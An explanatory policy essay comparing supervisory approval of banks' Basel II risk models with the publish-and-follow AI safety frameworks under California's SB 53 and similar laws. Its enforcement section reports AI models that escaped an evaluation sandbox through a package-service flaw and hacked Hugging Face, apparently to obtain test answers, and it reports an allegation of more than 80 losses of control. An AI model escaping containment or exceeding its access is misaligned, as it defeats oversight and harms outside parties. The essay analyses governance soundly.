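# Approving bank risk models before use and publishing AI safety frameworks without approval

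## How bank capital models and AI safety frameworks work

A bank uses a risk model to estimate how much it could lose. A frontier AI framework is a document that sets out how a developer of very capable AI systems will recognise and limit the most serious dangers those systems pose. In both cases, a firm judges its own risks, and people outside the firm suffer if it judges badly.

Under international banking standards, a bank may use its own model to calculate how much capital it must hold, but only after its supervisor has approved the model. A supervisor is a public authority that continuously examines a bank and can order it to change. By contrast, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the largest AI developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework, but no official approves it.

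### Why banks hold capital

Most of the money a bank lends belongs to other people, chiefly its depositors and bondholders. Its capital is roughly the part that belongs to its owners, and it absorbs losses first when borrowers fail to repay. A bank with €100 of loans, €92 of deposits and €8 of capital can lose €8 and still repay its depositors in full.

The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) divides a bank's loan losses into two parts. Expected losses are the yearly average. Banks treat them as a cost of doing business and cover them through the interest they charge and through provisions, which are sums set aside against bad loans. Unexpected losses are the peaks above that average. Banks know these peaks will occur now and then, but not when or how large they will be. Banks hold capital to absorb them because no borrower would pay an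 interest rate high enough to cover them all.

To set capital requirements, the Basel Committee chooses how often supervisors will tolerate a bank failing from credit losses, then calculates the capital needed to keep failures that rare. For the credit models described below, it chose a confidence level of 99.9% over one year, which means that losses should exceed a bank's capital about once in a thousand years. A bank could in principle hold enough capital to survive every borrower defaulting at once, but the Committee considers this economically inefficient.

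Without a legal minimum, a bank would probably hold less capital. It could put the money into profitable investments instead, and depositors, other banks and sometimes taxpayers would bear part of the cost if it failed. The law sets a minimum for this reason, and the same incentives make it awkward to let the bank calculate that minimum itself.

### Risk weights and the methods Basel II offered

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision is a body of central banks and supervisors that writes common standards for banks. The standards bind no bank until national authorities turn them into rules. The Basel Committee's *Basel II* (2004) replaced much of an earlier accord of 1988, and its core is a ratio:

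$$\frac{\text{capital}}{\text{risk-weighted assets}} \geq 8\%$$

A bank calculates its risk-weighted assets by multiplying the value of each asset by a weight for its risk. A €1 million loan with a weight of 20% counts as €200,000, and the bank needs 8% of that, or €16,000, in capital. With a weight of 150%, the same loan requires €120,000, so whoever sets the weights largely determines how much capital the bank needs.

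Under the standardised approach, regulators set the risk weights. The Basel Committee's *The First Pillar*, the part of Basel II on minimum capital, ties the weight of a company loan to the company's grade from an outside rating agency: 20% for AAA to AA-, 50% for A+ to A-, 100% for BBB+ to BB-, and 150% for anything lower. Loans to unrated companies get 100%, and loans fully secured on a home get 35%.

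The scheme is simple but coarse. It gives BBB and BB companies the same 100% weight, although default histories the Committee collected from the major rating agencies show that about 1% of BBB borrowers defaulted within three years, compared with 7.5% of BB borrowers. A strong company without a rating also gets the same weight as a mediocre one.

Basel II offered a second way to set a bank's capital requirement, based partly on the bank's own estimates. There were three types of internal model, one for each kind of risk, and they differ in how much of the calculation the bank does itself.

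For credit risk, the risk that borrowers do not repay, the bank uses its internal ratings. In the foundation version, it estimates only the probability of default, which is the share of borrowers in a given grade who default within a year. In the advanced version, it also estimates the loss given default (the percentage of the debt it will not recover) and the exposure at default (how much the borrower will owe at that point), and calculates the maturity of the loan. In both versions, the Basel Committee requires every bank to feed its estimates through the same published risk-weight functions, so the bank's "internal model" is really a set of internal inputs.

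Operational risk covers losses from causes such as fraud, failed systems and staff errors. Basel II gave banks much more freedom in measuring it. Under the Advanced Measurement Approaches, a bank's capital requirement was the figure produced by its own measurement system, and the Basel Committee declined to prescribe a method or a statistical distribution. The Committee did require the bank to show that its figure captured severe, rare losses to a standard comparable with the 99.9% confidence level used for credit risk.

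In January 1996 the Basel Committee issued an amendment to the 1988 accord to cover market risk, the risk that prices move against a bank's trading positions. It usually counts as the first time approved internal models set a bank's capital requirement. Basel II kept this arrangement, and the Committee's *Basel II* (2006), a compilation of the rules then in force, includes the amendment. Market and operational risk yield a capital charge directly, without weights, so the bank multiplies the charge by 12.5 (the reciprocal of 8%) and adds the result to its risk-weighted assets.

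Banks needed their supervisor's approval to use internal models for credit and operational risk, as they already did for market risk. A bank without approval for its credit ratings used the standardised approach. Banks still have a choice between two methods for credit risk under the Basel Committee's current standards, though the details have changed.

### A €1 billion loan book

A single estimate can greatly affect how much capital a bank needs. Suppose a bank has lent €1 billion to large companies that have no external credit rating. Under the standardised approach, the risk weight is 100%, so the bank needs €80 million of capital.

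Now suppose the bank has permission to use its own default probabilities. It expects to lose 45% of the debt when a borrower defaults, and the loans have a maturity of 2.5 years. Basel II's annexes, which open with the Basel Committee's *The 15% of Tier 1 Limit on Innovative Instruments*, include a table of illustrative weights based on these assumptions.

| Method | Risk weight | Risk-weighted assets | Capital at 8% |
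|---|---|---|---|
| Standardised approach, unrated companies | 100% | €1,000 million | €80.0 million |
| Own estimate, default probability 1% | 92.32% | €923 million | €73.9 million |
| Own estimate, default probability 0.5% | 69.61% | €696 million | €55.7 million |

The weights come from a formula that the Basel Committee sets out in its explanatory note. In slightly rearranged form, the capital required per euro of loan is

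$$K = \left[ LGD \cdot N\!\left( \frac{G(PD) + \sqrt{R}\; G(0.999)}{\sqrt{1-R}} \right) - PD \cdot LGD \right] \cdot \frac{1 + (M - 2.5)\,b}{1 - 1.5\,b}$$

Here *PD* is the default probability, *LGD* the loss given default and *M* the maturity in years. *N* is the standard normal distribution function and *G* its inverse. *R* measures how closely the borrowers' finances follow the general economy, and *b* adjusts for maturity. The Committee defines *R* and *b* as functions of *PD*, so in the foundation version of this example the bank controls only *PD*.

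For the 1% estimate, the term with *N* converts the average default rate into the rate for a year so bad that only one in a thousand is worse, about 14%. At a 45% loss on each default, the bank would lose about €63 million in such a year. The formula subtracts the expected loss of €4.5 million, because interest and provisions should cover it, which leaves roughly €59 million. The maturity adjustment raises this by about a quarter, to €73.9 million. With an estimate of 0.5%, the default rate in that bad a year falls to just under 10%, and the same steps give €55.7 million.

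Halving the estimate therefore cuts required capital by €18 million, about a quarter, even though the borrowers have not changed. Basel II also provided for a scaling factor on these results, provisionally 1.06, which would raise the two figures to about €78 million and €59 million but hardly change the gap between them. The bank does not always gain by using its own figures. At a default probability of 1.3%, the risk weight is already 100.95%, slightly above the standardised one.

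A supervisor cannot tell from last year's defaults which estimate is right. Companies tend to fail in clusters, when the economy is weak, so a loan book with a true average default rate of 1% has low rates in many years and very high rates in a few. Under the formula's assumptions, a large book like this would show a default rate below 0.5% in about half of all years. A bank could report 0.5% in good faith because its records cover only a short period when few companies defaulted, or it could choose that period deliberately to get a lower capital requirement, and the two applications would look much alike.

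The Basel Committee says it chose a confidence level as high as 99.9% partly because estimates would contain errors. The high level protects against honest mistakes, but it does less against mistakes that mostly run in one direction, which are to be expected when banks benefit from low estimates.

Banks on the advanced version also estimate the loss given default. Capital is proportional to this estimate, so a bank that puts it at 40% instead of 45% needs a ninth less capital. The Basel Committee's *Application guidance* shows the effect in its current table of illustrative risk weights, which assumes 40% for corporate loans. The weight is now 82.06% for a default probability of 1% and 61.88% for 0.5%. The temptation to underestimate default probability remains after the revision, because halving the estimate still cuts capital by about a quarter.

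### What a frontier AI framework contains

AI developers have written procedures but no equivalent of the 8% ratio. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, defines a frontier AI framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks" (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). A catastrophic risk is, in short, the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The major developers had already begun to publish such frameworks voluntarily, as the California legislature noted when it made publication compulsory for the largest of them.

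An AI safety framework mainly works by linking capability thresholds to safeguards. The developer describes an ability that would make a model dangerous, then tests its models for that ability. If a model has it, the developer applies the safeguards specified for that threshold and considers whether they are adequate when deciding whether to release the model.

Suppose a developer writes that a model crosses the threshold for biological weapons if it enables someone with basic scientific training to produce a known pathogen that they could not have produced with textbooks and a search engine. To test this, the developer gives one group of volunteers the model and another group only the internet, and has experts compare the two groups' plans. As a safeguard, the developer commits not to release a model over the threshold until it has installed filters that block such help and a team of testers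 has tried and failed to bypass them.

In this chain, a finding that a model is under the threshold is much like a low default probability in the loan example. It spares the firm an expense (here the filters, the testing and a delayed release), the firm produces it from its own evidence, and an outsider who sees only the conclusion can't easily tell a careful finding from a convenient one. A developer could set a rather high bar for "enables" or recruit volunteers who use the model poorly, and either choice would make the model more likely to be found under the threshold.

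An AI developer controls far more than a bank does. When a bank estimates default probabilities, regulators have already fixed the formula, the confidence level and the minimum capital ratio. Under SB 53, the developer chooses the threshold, the test and the safeguard. The law defines the harm but doesn't state how unlikely the developer must make it. The closest parallel in banking is the operational-risk model. Banks devised their own methods for these models too, but the Basel Committee set a standard of caution and the supervisor had to approve the result.

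The table sets the bank's credit-risk model beside the AI framework.

| | Bank's internal credit model under Basel II | Frontier AI framework under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the method | The Basel Committee writes the formula; the bank develops the estimates that go into it | The developer writes the thresholds, tests and safeguards |
| Who checks it | The bank's supervisor, in addition to the bank's own checks | The developer, with outside evaluators to the extent that its framework provides for them; no official approves it |
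| When | Before the bank may use the model to calculate required capital, and again during its use | The developer reviews its assessments when it decides to release a model or use it extensively in-house, and reviews the framework at least once a year |
| What the firm must do if the check fails | Use the standardised approach, which in the example means €80 million of capital | Whatever its own framework prescribes; the law obliges the developer to comply with that framework |

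## What the AI framework laws require and what officials can do

Laws like SB 53 require AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and to follow them. The state can fine a developer that breaks its own framework, but it can't make the developer commit to more, because no official judges whether the framework is good enough.

### The ten subjects of a California framework

The main duties fall on "large frontier developers". These are companies that train general-purpose models with more than 10^26 computing operations and that had, together with their affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Under section 22757.12 of California's Business and Professions Code, as archived by AGORA, such a company's framework must describe how it approaches ten subjects:

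1. building national standards, international standards and industry best practice into the framework
2. setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and testing models against them
3. applying safeguards according to the results of those tests
4. reviewing the results and the safeguards when it decides to release a model or use it extensively in-house
5. using third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards
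6. updating the framework, and deciding when a model has changed enough to need a new public report
7. protecting the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft or tampering
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. governing itself internally so that staff follow these procedures
10. managing catastrophic risks from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight

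The list details the topics a framework must cover but not how much a developer must do about each one. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that legislators received shortly before the final votes, says the bill sets no particular standards and simply requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. On that reading, a developer could cover the fifth subject by writing that it invites outside testers when it sees fit.

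### Reports, redactions and penalties

A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must include basic product information, such as the model's intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, and describe the other steps it took to follow its framework. There is no waiting period between report and release, so a reader who finds a flaw in the assessment may well find it after the public already has the model.

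Models that stay inside the company don't trigger this report, because SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to third parties. Instead, a large developer sends summaries of its assessments of the risks from internal use to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency. It does so every three months unless it specifies another reasonable schedule. The summaries are confidential and exempt from California's public records law.

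SB 53 does not make clear what the Office should do with the internal-use summaries. The law requires the Office to review reports of critical safety incidents, but it does not require the Office to review the summaries or give it the power to send one back as inadequate. In February 2026, a month after the law took effect, the Office had not yet released its official reporting system, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Developers had to use contact details on its website instead.

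A developer can redact the documents it publishes where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years. It does not have to send the full version to anyone, so it is possible that no official has read an entire framework that the state is supposed to enforce.

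SB 53 also bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. For large developers, the ban extends to statements about whether they are following their frameworks. There is an exception for statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. The exception covers only statements, so a developer that fails to follow its framework because it honestly misread it still violates the law, although a court might consider that honesty when deciding how severe the violation was.

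The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. Members of the public cannot sue over a breach, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). For the smallest company that counts as a large frontier developer, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million and required independent audits from 2030 and public disclosure of the internal-use assessments. The legislature dropped all three to meet opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

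SB 53 penalises developers for breaking their own commitments, so the penalty clause by itself favours weak or vague ones. If the developer in the earlier biological-weapons example releases a model over its threshold without the filters it promised, it violates the law. A competitor that set its threshold too high for any model to reach can release the same model without filters and comply. Publicity gives developers a reason to make stronger commitments, because outsiders can compare the two frameworks and embarrass the competitor.

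Employees are the Attorney General's one source of information besides published documents and incident reports. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against employees responsible for safety risks who report a serious danger or a violation, and it requires large developers to give these employees an anonymous internal channel. This may be the most useful part of the law for enforcement, because usually only employees can see a breach of a framework.

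### Other American laws

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires frameworks to cover similar topics to SB 53, but it gives developers a specific state office to deal with, known as DIGIT. A large developer must register with DIGIT before operating in New York. Registration gives the office a list of the companies it oversees, but it doesn't involve approving their frameworks. DIGIT's main similarity to bank supervision is that it is part of the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises the state's banks.

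The bill that New York's legislature first passed, in June 2025, would have gone further by barring a large developer from releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The state would have had a standard that did not depend on what the developer had written, although officials would still have applied it only after the developer had made its own decision. The governor and legislature replaced the bill's text with language closer to California's.

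Illinois will be the first state to require large developers to have an independent audit every year, starting on 1 January 2028, under SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. Developers will publish redacted summaries of the audits and give the full reports to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General, according to the National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. Illinois officials will therefore see evidence that California officials would have to subpoena. But the auditor checks whether the developer complied with its own framework, so a developer with an undemanding framework should pass easily.

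In 2026 California added two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, about the outsiders who check AI developers. Under the 2025 draft of SB 813, the state would have recognised private organisations that could certify AI models, and a developer with a certificate would have gained some protection in lawsuits over harm the model caused. A developer that was refused a certificate would have lacked this protection but could still have released the model. The 2025 draft of AB 1405 would have required auditors to enrol with the state and given the public a way to report auditors' misconduct.

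### The European Union

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest duties for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk". It presumes a model poses such risk if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Companies that provide these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary. A signatory writes a safety and security framework and gives an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, within five business days of adopting it. It also writes a report on each model explaining why it considers the model's risks acceptable. In most cases, the report must reach the AI Office by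 the time the model goes on the market.

The Commission has been able to enforce these requirements since August 2026. Through the AI Office, it can demand documents and test a model itself, with access to the source code if necessary. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can require the company to reduce the risk. It can also restrict a model's availability or require the company to withdraw or recall it. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

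Of these laws, the EU's is the closest to bank supervision, because officials read the unredacted framework and can act if they judge the company's safeguards too weak. But a developer can sell its model without waiting for an answer from the AI Office, whereas a bank must keep using the standardised approach until its supervisor approves its risk model.

| Law | Who reads the framework | When | Can anyone reject it? |
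|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | The public, with redactions; no official has a duty to read it | Once the developer publishes it, and again after material changes | No; the Attorney General can sue over a breach |
| New York RAISE Act | The public; DIGIT registers the developer | From January 2027 | No; registration doesn't depend on the framework's quality |
| Illinois SB 315 | The public and an independent auditor; two state bodies get the full audit report | From January 2028, with an audit every year | No; the auditor reports on compliance |
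| California SB 813 (2025 draft) | A private certifier, if the developer applies | Before the certifier issues a certificate | The certifier can refuse, but the developer may still release the model |
| California AB 1405 (2025 draft) | Nobody under this law, which covers the conduct of auditors | Not applicable | No |
| EU AI Act with its Code of Practice | The AI Office, without redactions | Within days of adoption, with a report on each model around its release | Not in advance; the Commission can later demand safeguards or restrict the model |

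### Enforcement up to December 2026

The first public accusation under SB 53 came about six weeks after the law took effect, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without the safeguards required by the company's own Preparedness Framework. OpenAI released the model on 5 February 2026, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the company's first to reach "high" for cybersecurity under the framework, as Fortune (2026) reported. For models with high cybersecurity risk, the framework requires special safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for instance by deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

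OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework but, according to Fortune, conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It pointed to the safety report it had published with the model, where it had said that the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to pursue a task for a long time without human help.

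Outsiders can't easily tell who was right, which is a weakness of the scheme. OpenAI wrote the rule and published its clarification together with the model the rule was supposed to govern. If the Midas Project's reading is correct, OpenAI broke the law even if it acted in good faith. Only a court could settle the question, and only if the Attorney General sued. He had taken no publicly known action on the allegation by December 2026. A supervisor who had to approve the framework could have asked OpenAI in advance what the sentence meant.

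A much larger test followed in July. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks so that the results would be accurate. The models were supposed to stay in a sandbox, an isolated set of computers whose only connection to the internet was a service for fetching software packages. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. Then they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to find the test's answers. Hugging Face discovered and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own models.

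KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* concluded that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack. The statute lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Three involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, and the attack doesn't seem to have caused any of these. The fourth, which is broader, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must show a materially higher catastrophic risk and occur outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior".

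KQED treats the last phrase as excluding OpenAI's test, meaning that a developer should be free to provoke bad behaviour in a test without reporting each success. But OpenAI designed this test to measure hacking, not deception of OpenAI, so a lawyer could argue that the exclusion doesn't apply. The state would still have to show that the models had deceived the company and that catastrophic risk had risen materially. Either way, the public wouldn't learn from the state whether OpenAI had filed a report, because incident reports are exempt from public records law. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report on incidents, but in anonymous and aggregated form.

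California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena around the end of September. In *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), his office said developers must make sure their models don't carry out cyberattacks, whether during testing and development or after release. The state sued on 16 November.

In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office sues under older, more general laws, the Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance. It alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, failed to follow its own internal policies, and missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had already escaped. It also says that OpenAI admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes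 UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these were the company's own reports of lost control, not confirmed cyberattacks.

SB 53 prohibits conduct close to misleading the public and breaking one's own safety policy, but the state sued under older laws, probably because of the remedies they offer. SB 53's penalty clause provides for fines. Under the older laws, the state is asking the court to order changes in how OpenAI works, make it give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. The Unfair Competition Law also covers business practices that are unlawful under other statutes, so the state could in principle use a breach of SB 53 as part of such a case.

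OpenAI disputes the accusations. Its spokesman Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit seemed to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He said OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed technical and independent reports. The claims were unproven when the state filed them, and the 80 incidents would not set OpenAI apart if other developers had similar numbers.

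The two sides also disagree about how much OpenAI has disclosed. According to the complaint, the company answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it briefed the Attorney General's office several times and did not stonewall. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, said in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) that one benefit of the lawsuit could be a fuller account of what happened, because the court can force OpenAI to hand over evidence. A bank supervisor should already have such an account or be able to get one by asking, but California may have to litigate for it, and a settlement before trial could keep much of it private.

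Four days before the state sued, four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, filed their own case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Private parties can't enforce SB 53, so the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) also relies on unfair competition law. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that the groups want a court to halt the development of new models. Halting development would be a far blunter measure than refusing a framework, and a judge with no technical staff would have to decide whether to order it.

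The Federal Trade Commission has opened an industry-wide investigation, and 15 other states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the attack. But no American official is publicly known to have penalised a developer under a frontier AI framework law. That record covers only one year. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, said in February 2026 that it was too soon to judge the law. The New York law and the first duties under the Illinois law do not take effect until 1 January 2027.

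### The case for publication without approval

In 2024, California's legislature passed an earlier, stronger bill, SB 1047, also by Wiener, which would have required developers to test some models for safety before release. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and his veto message is often cited against strict AI regulation. One of his main objections was that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller models might prove just as dangerous. He also wanted rules that were based on evidence about how AI capabilities develop and that could keep up with the technology.

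The first objection is a weaker argument for SB 53 than its supporters might like, because SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, also applies only above a computing threshold. SB 1047 would not have required an official to approve anything. Still, the worry about false security applies somewhat to approval. If an official approves a framework built on unreliable tests, the public may trust it more than it deserves, and the developer can cite the approval after an accident.

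After the veto, Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the group recommended transparency as a way to produce the evidence that policymakers lacked. The underlying argument is that officials would have little basis for approving or rejecting a framework. The Basel Committee could choose a confidence level of 99.9% for Basel II because defaults can be counted and rating agencies had decades of records. Nobody has comparable records for AI catastrophes, and experts still disagree about how to infer the risk of an actual attack from a test with volunteers. If developers publish their methods, researchers can compare them and a standard may emerge.

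Most of the people who understand frontier models best work for the companies that build them, and California assigned the incoming reports to an agency that mainly handles disasters such as fires and floods. An examiner who can't follow a developer's evidence will probably approve everything or refuse whatever is unfamiliar.

In AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey argues that lawmakers should start by requiring disclosure, because detailed rules would lag behind the technology. OpenAI, for example, launched GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, and by July it was testing GPT-5.6 Sol together with a more capable unreleased model. If an official took a year to examine a model, the developer would have replaced it before the official reached a decision.

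Supporters of publication also want developers to be free to improve their methods. If a company needed permission for every better test, it might keep using a worse one that an official had already accepted. This is a real concern, but it bears more on how to design approval than on whether to require it. Under Basel II, banks needed approval for their operational-risk models but were free to choose the method.

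Critics reply that publication depends on outsiders being able to check what the developer has written, and that the laws give them little to check it with. Outsiders see summaries and redacted documents. The working group anticipated part of this criticism when it named third-party evaluations, whistleblower protections and public information sharing as key instruments of transparency. The legislature copied that principle into the opening findings of SB 53 but left out third-party evaluations. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports Wiener's prediction that audits could return under California's next governor.

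Critics also argue that a promise gives weak protection if its author can rewrite it. SB 53 lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so everyone can see when a promise is weakened, but nobody has the power to block the change. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned earlier promises to pause development if their models approached certain danger points. Competition makes this likely, because a company that keeps a promise to pause loses ground to one that drops it.

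In August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI called for California to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Two years earlier, it had fought hard against SB 1047. Its new position doesn't amount to support for official approval, and an established company may have commercial reasons to welcome rules that smaller rivals would find expensive. Still, the change makes it harder to argue that the present law is as much as the industry can bear.

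The attack is limited evidence for requiring approval. It happened during internal testing, before any decision to release the model involved, so an approval regime that covered only releases would have missed it. A regime that covered the whole framework would have had a better chance of catching the problem, because SB 53's tenth subject already includes models that get around oversight during internal use. The examiner would then have had to ask how OpenAI isolated its test machines, whether anyone had tried to break out through the package service, and how quickly staff would notice an escape. To refuse permission over a bad answer, the examiner would also have needed a written requirement that the answer failed to meet.

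## Writing standards that an application can be tested against

In Basel II, the Basel Committee set out more than twenty pages of minimum requirements for banks' credit ratings. A bank must show its supervisor that it meets them when it applies to use its own estimates, and must keep meeting them afterwards.

### What Basel II requires of a rating system

Many of the minimum requirements are objectives, and the bank chooses how to reach them. The Committee did not want to dictate the details of risk management, because markets, products and rating methods differ. Its general principle is that a rating system must provide "a meaningful differentiation of risk" and reasonably accurate, consistent estimates. More specific requirements cover the bank's work from designing the ratings to using them.

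The design standards require a bank to grade each borrower by how likely it is to default, and to record separately the features of the loan, such as collateral, that affect how much the bank would recover. Two loans to the same company normally get the same borrower grade, so good collateral can't raise a weak company's grade. A bank with several rating systems must not assign a borrower to whichever one gives the lowest capital requirement.

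The requirements on daily operation mostly cover who approves ratings and what the bank records. Whoever approves a rating must not stand to gain directly from the loan. If staff override the model's rating, the bank must identify the override and track how the affected loans perform. It must also keep each borrower's rating history, including the method, the key data and the person or model responsible.

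The Committee fixed a common definition of default for banks to use in their estimates, since a bank could otherwise lower its default rate by redefining the word. A borrower defaults when it is more than 90 days late on a material debt, or when the bank thinks it unlikely to pay in full. The default probability for each grade of company borrower must be a long-run average of yearly default rates, and estimates of loss must allow for recessions, when collateral often sells for less. The bank must then add "a margin of conservatism" for likely errors, with a larger margin where the data are poorer.

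Other requirements cover validation, governance and use. The use test, for example, prevents a bank from keeping a flattering set of ratings solely for its supervisor. Disclosure, the last requirement on the Committee's list, is one of many conditions for a bank, whereas SB 53 relies on publication for most of its effect.

A supervisor can check some of these requirements by counting or by looking up a record. Others need judgement.

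| Area | What the supervisor can count or look up | What the supervisor must judge |
|---|---|---|
| Rating design | At least seven grades for borrowers that have not defaulted and one for those that have | Whether the grades have "excessive concentrations" of borrowers |
| Operation | A fresh rating for each company borrower at least once a year | Whether the people who approve ratings are really independent |
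| Data history | At least five years of data for default probabilities, and seven for losses on company loans | Whether the conditions behind the data resemble those the bank now faces |
| Estimation | Default recorded once a borrower is more than 90 days late | Whether the margin of conservatism is large enough |
| Validation | A comparison of estimates with outcomes at least once a year | Whether the differences cast doubt on the estimates |
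| Governance | Approval by the board or its committee, and a yearly review by internal audit | Whether senior managers have a good understanding of the system |
| Use | At least three years' use of a broadly compliant system before approval | Whether ratings play "an essential role" in lending decisions |

A numerical requirement is easy to check, but a bank can often meet it without serving the requirement's purpose. A bank could create seven grades and put nearly every borrower into one of them, which is why the Committee also has supervisors look at concentrations.

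Five years of data can also mislead. The loan book in the earlier example has a true average default rate of 1%. Under the formula's assumptions, and if each year were independent of the last, its five-year average would be below 0.5% about one time in five. The real chance is probably higher, because booms and recessions last longer than a year. A bank with such an average would meet the data requirement but calculate about a quarter less capital than it needs. The Committee partly addresses this by requiring a bank to use a longer period if it has relevant data, so it can't simply choose its five best years.

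Supervisors who use judgement can catch cases that a count would miss, but their decisions are harder to predict. Because "meaningful" has no numerical threshold, two supervisors could reach different conclusions about the same bank. A bank that has spent years preparing its application would have good reason to complain if the outcome depended on which supervisor reviewed it.

Basel II avoids much of this difficulty with one requirement, that written rating definitions be clear enough for outsiders, including supervisors, "to replicate rating assignments". An examiner could take 100 loan files, have an independent analyst grade them using only the written criteria, and count the matches. Basel II sets no minimum number of matches, but a low count is evidence that the criteria are vague, and the bank and the supervisor can then argue about a test result instead of the meaning of an adjective.

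National authorities can also change the balance between counting and judgement when they turn Basel II into rules. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand's *BPR134 IRB Minimum System Requirements* (2024) keeps the seven grades but replaces Basel II's requirement of three years' use of the ratings with "a credible track record". It also prints guidance in shaded boxes and makes everything outside them binding. This is useful practice for anyone drafting a standard, because applicants can see which sentences they could fail on.

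### Why the Committee wrote the formula itself

The minimum requirements leave out the formula that turns estimates into capital, because the Basel Committee fixed it for every bank. In its explanatory note, the Committee says that the capital for a loan had to depend only on that loan's risk, whatever else the bank held. More advanced models account for the whole portfolio, so a loan to a shipping company needs more capital at a bank that already lends heavily to shipping. The Committee thought this would be too complex for most banks and supervisors, and it wanted a method that many countries could use.

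The mathematics behind this choice came largely from Michael Gordy, an economist at the Federal Reserve. In *A Risk-Factor Model Foundation for Ratings-Based Bank Capital Rules*, Gordy (2002) showed that a loan-by-loan charge matches the result of modeling the whole portfolio only under certain conditions. One is that a single common factor, roughly the state of the economy, explains why borrowers tend to default together. The Committee's version also assumes many relatively small loans, so that bad luck at individual companies averages out.

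Few banks fit these assumptions exactly. The Committee calibrated the formula for well-diversified banks and expected others to address their concentrations separately, with oversight from their supervisors. The formula itself does not raise the shipping bank's capital requirement to account for its concentration.

In return, the supervisor has much less to examine. It can compare a default probability with actual defaults, but it would find it much harder to check a bank's own theory of how defaults cluster in a once-in-a-thousand-years recession. A common formula also makes banks easier to compare. If two banks report different capital for similar loans, the difference must come from their inputs.

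The Committee considered setting a formula for converting average losses on defaulted loans into losses during a recession. It decided that a single formula would be inappropriate because banks were still developing their methods for estimating these losses. Instead, it let banks on the advanced version make the estimates, subject to supervisory standards. A regulator of frontier AI would be in the same position on almost every subject.

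### Turning one item of SB 53 into a requirement

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53) only requires a framework that "describes how the large frontier developer approaches" each subject. An official could find a description missing or false, but would have no standard for judging whether it is adequate.

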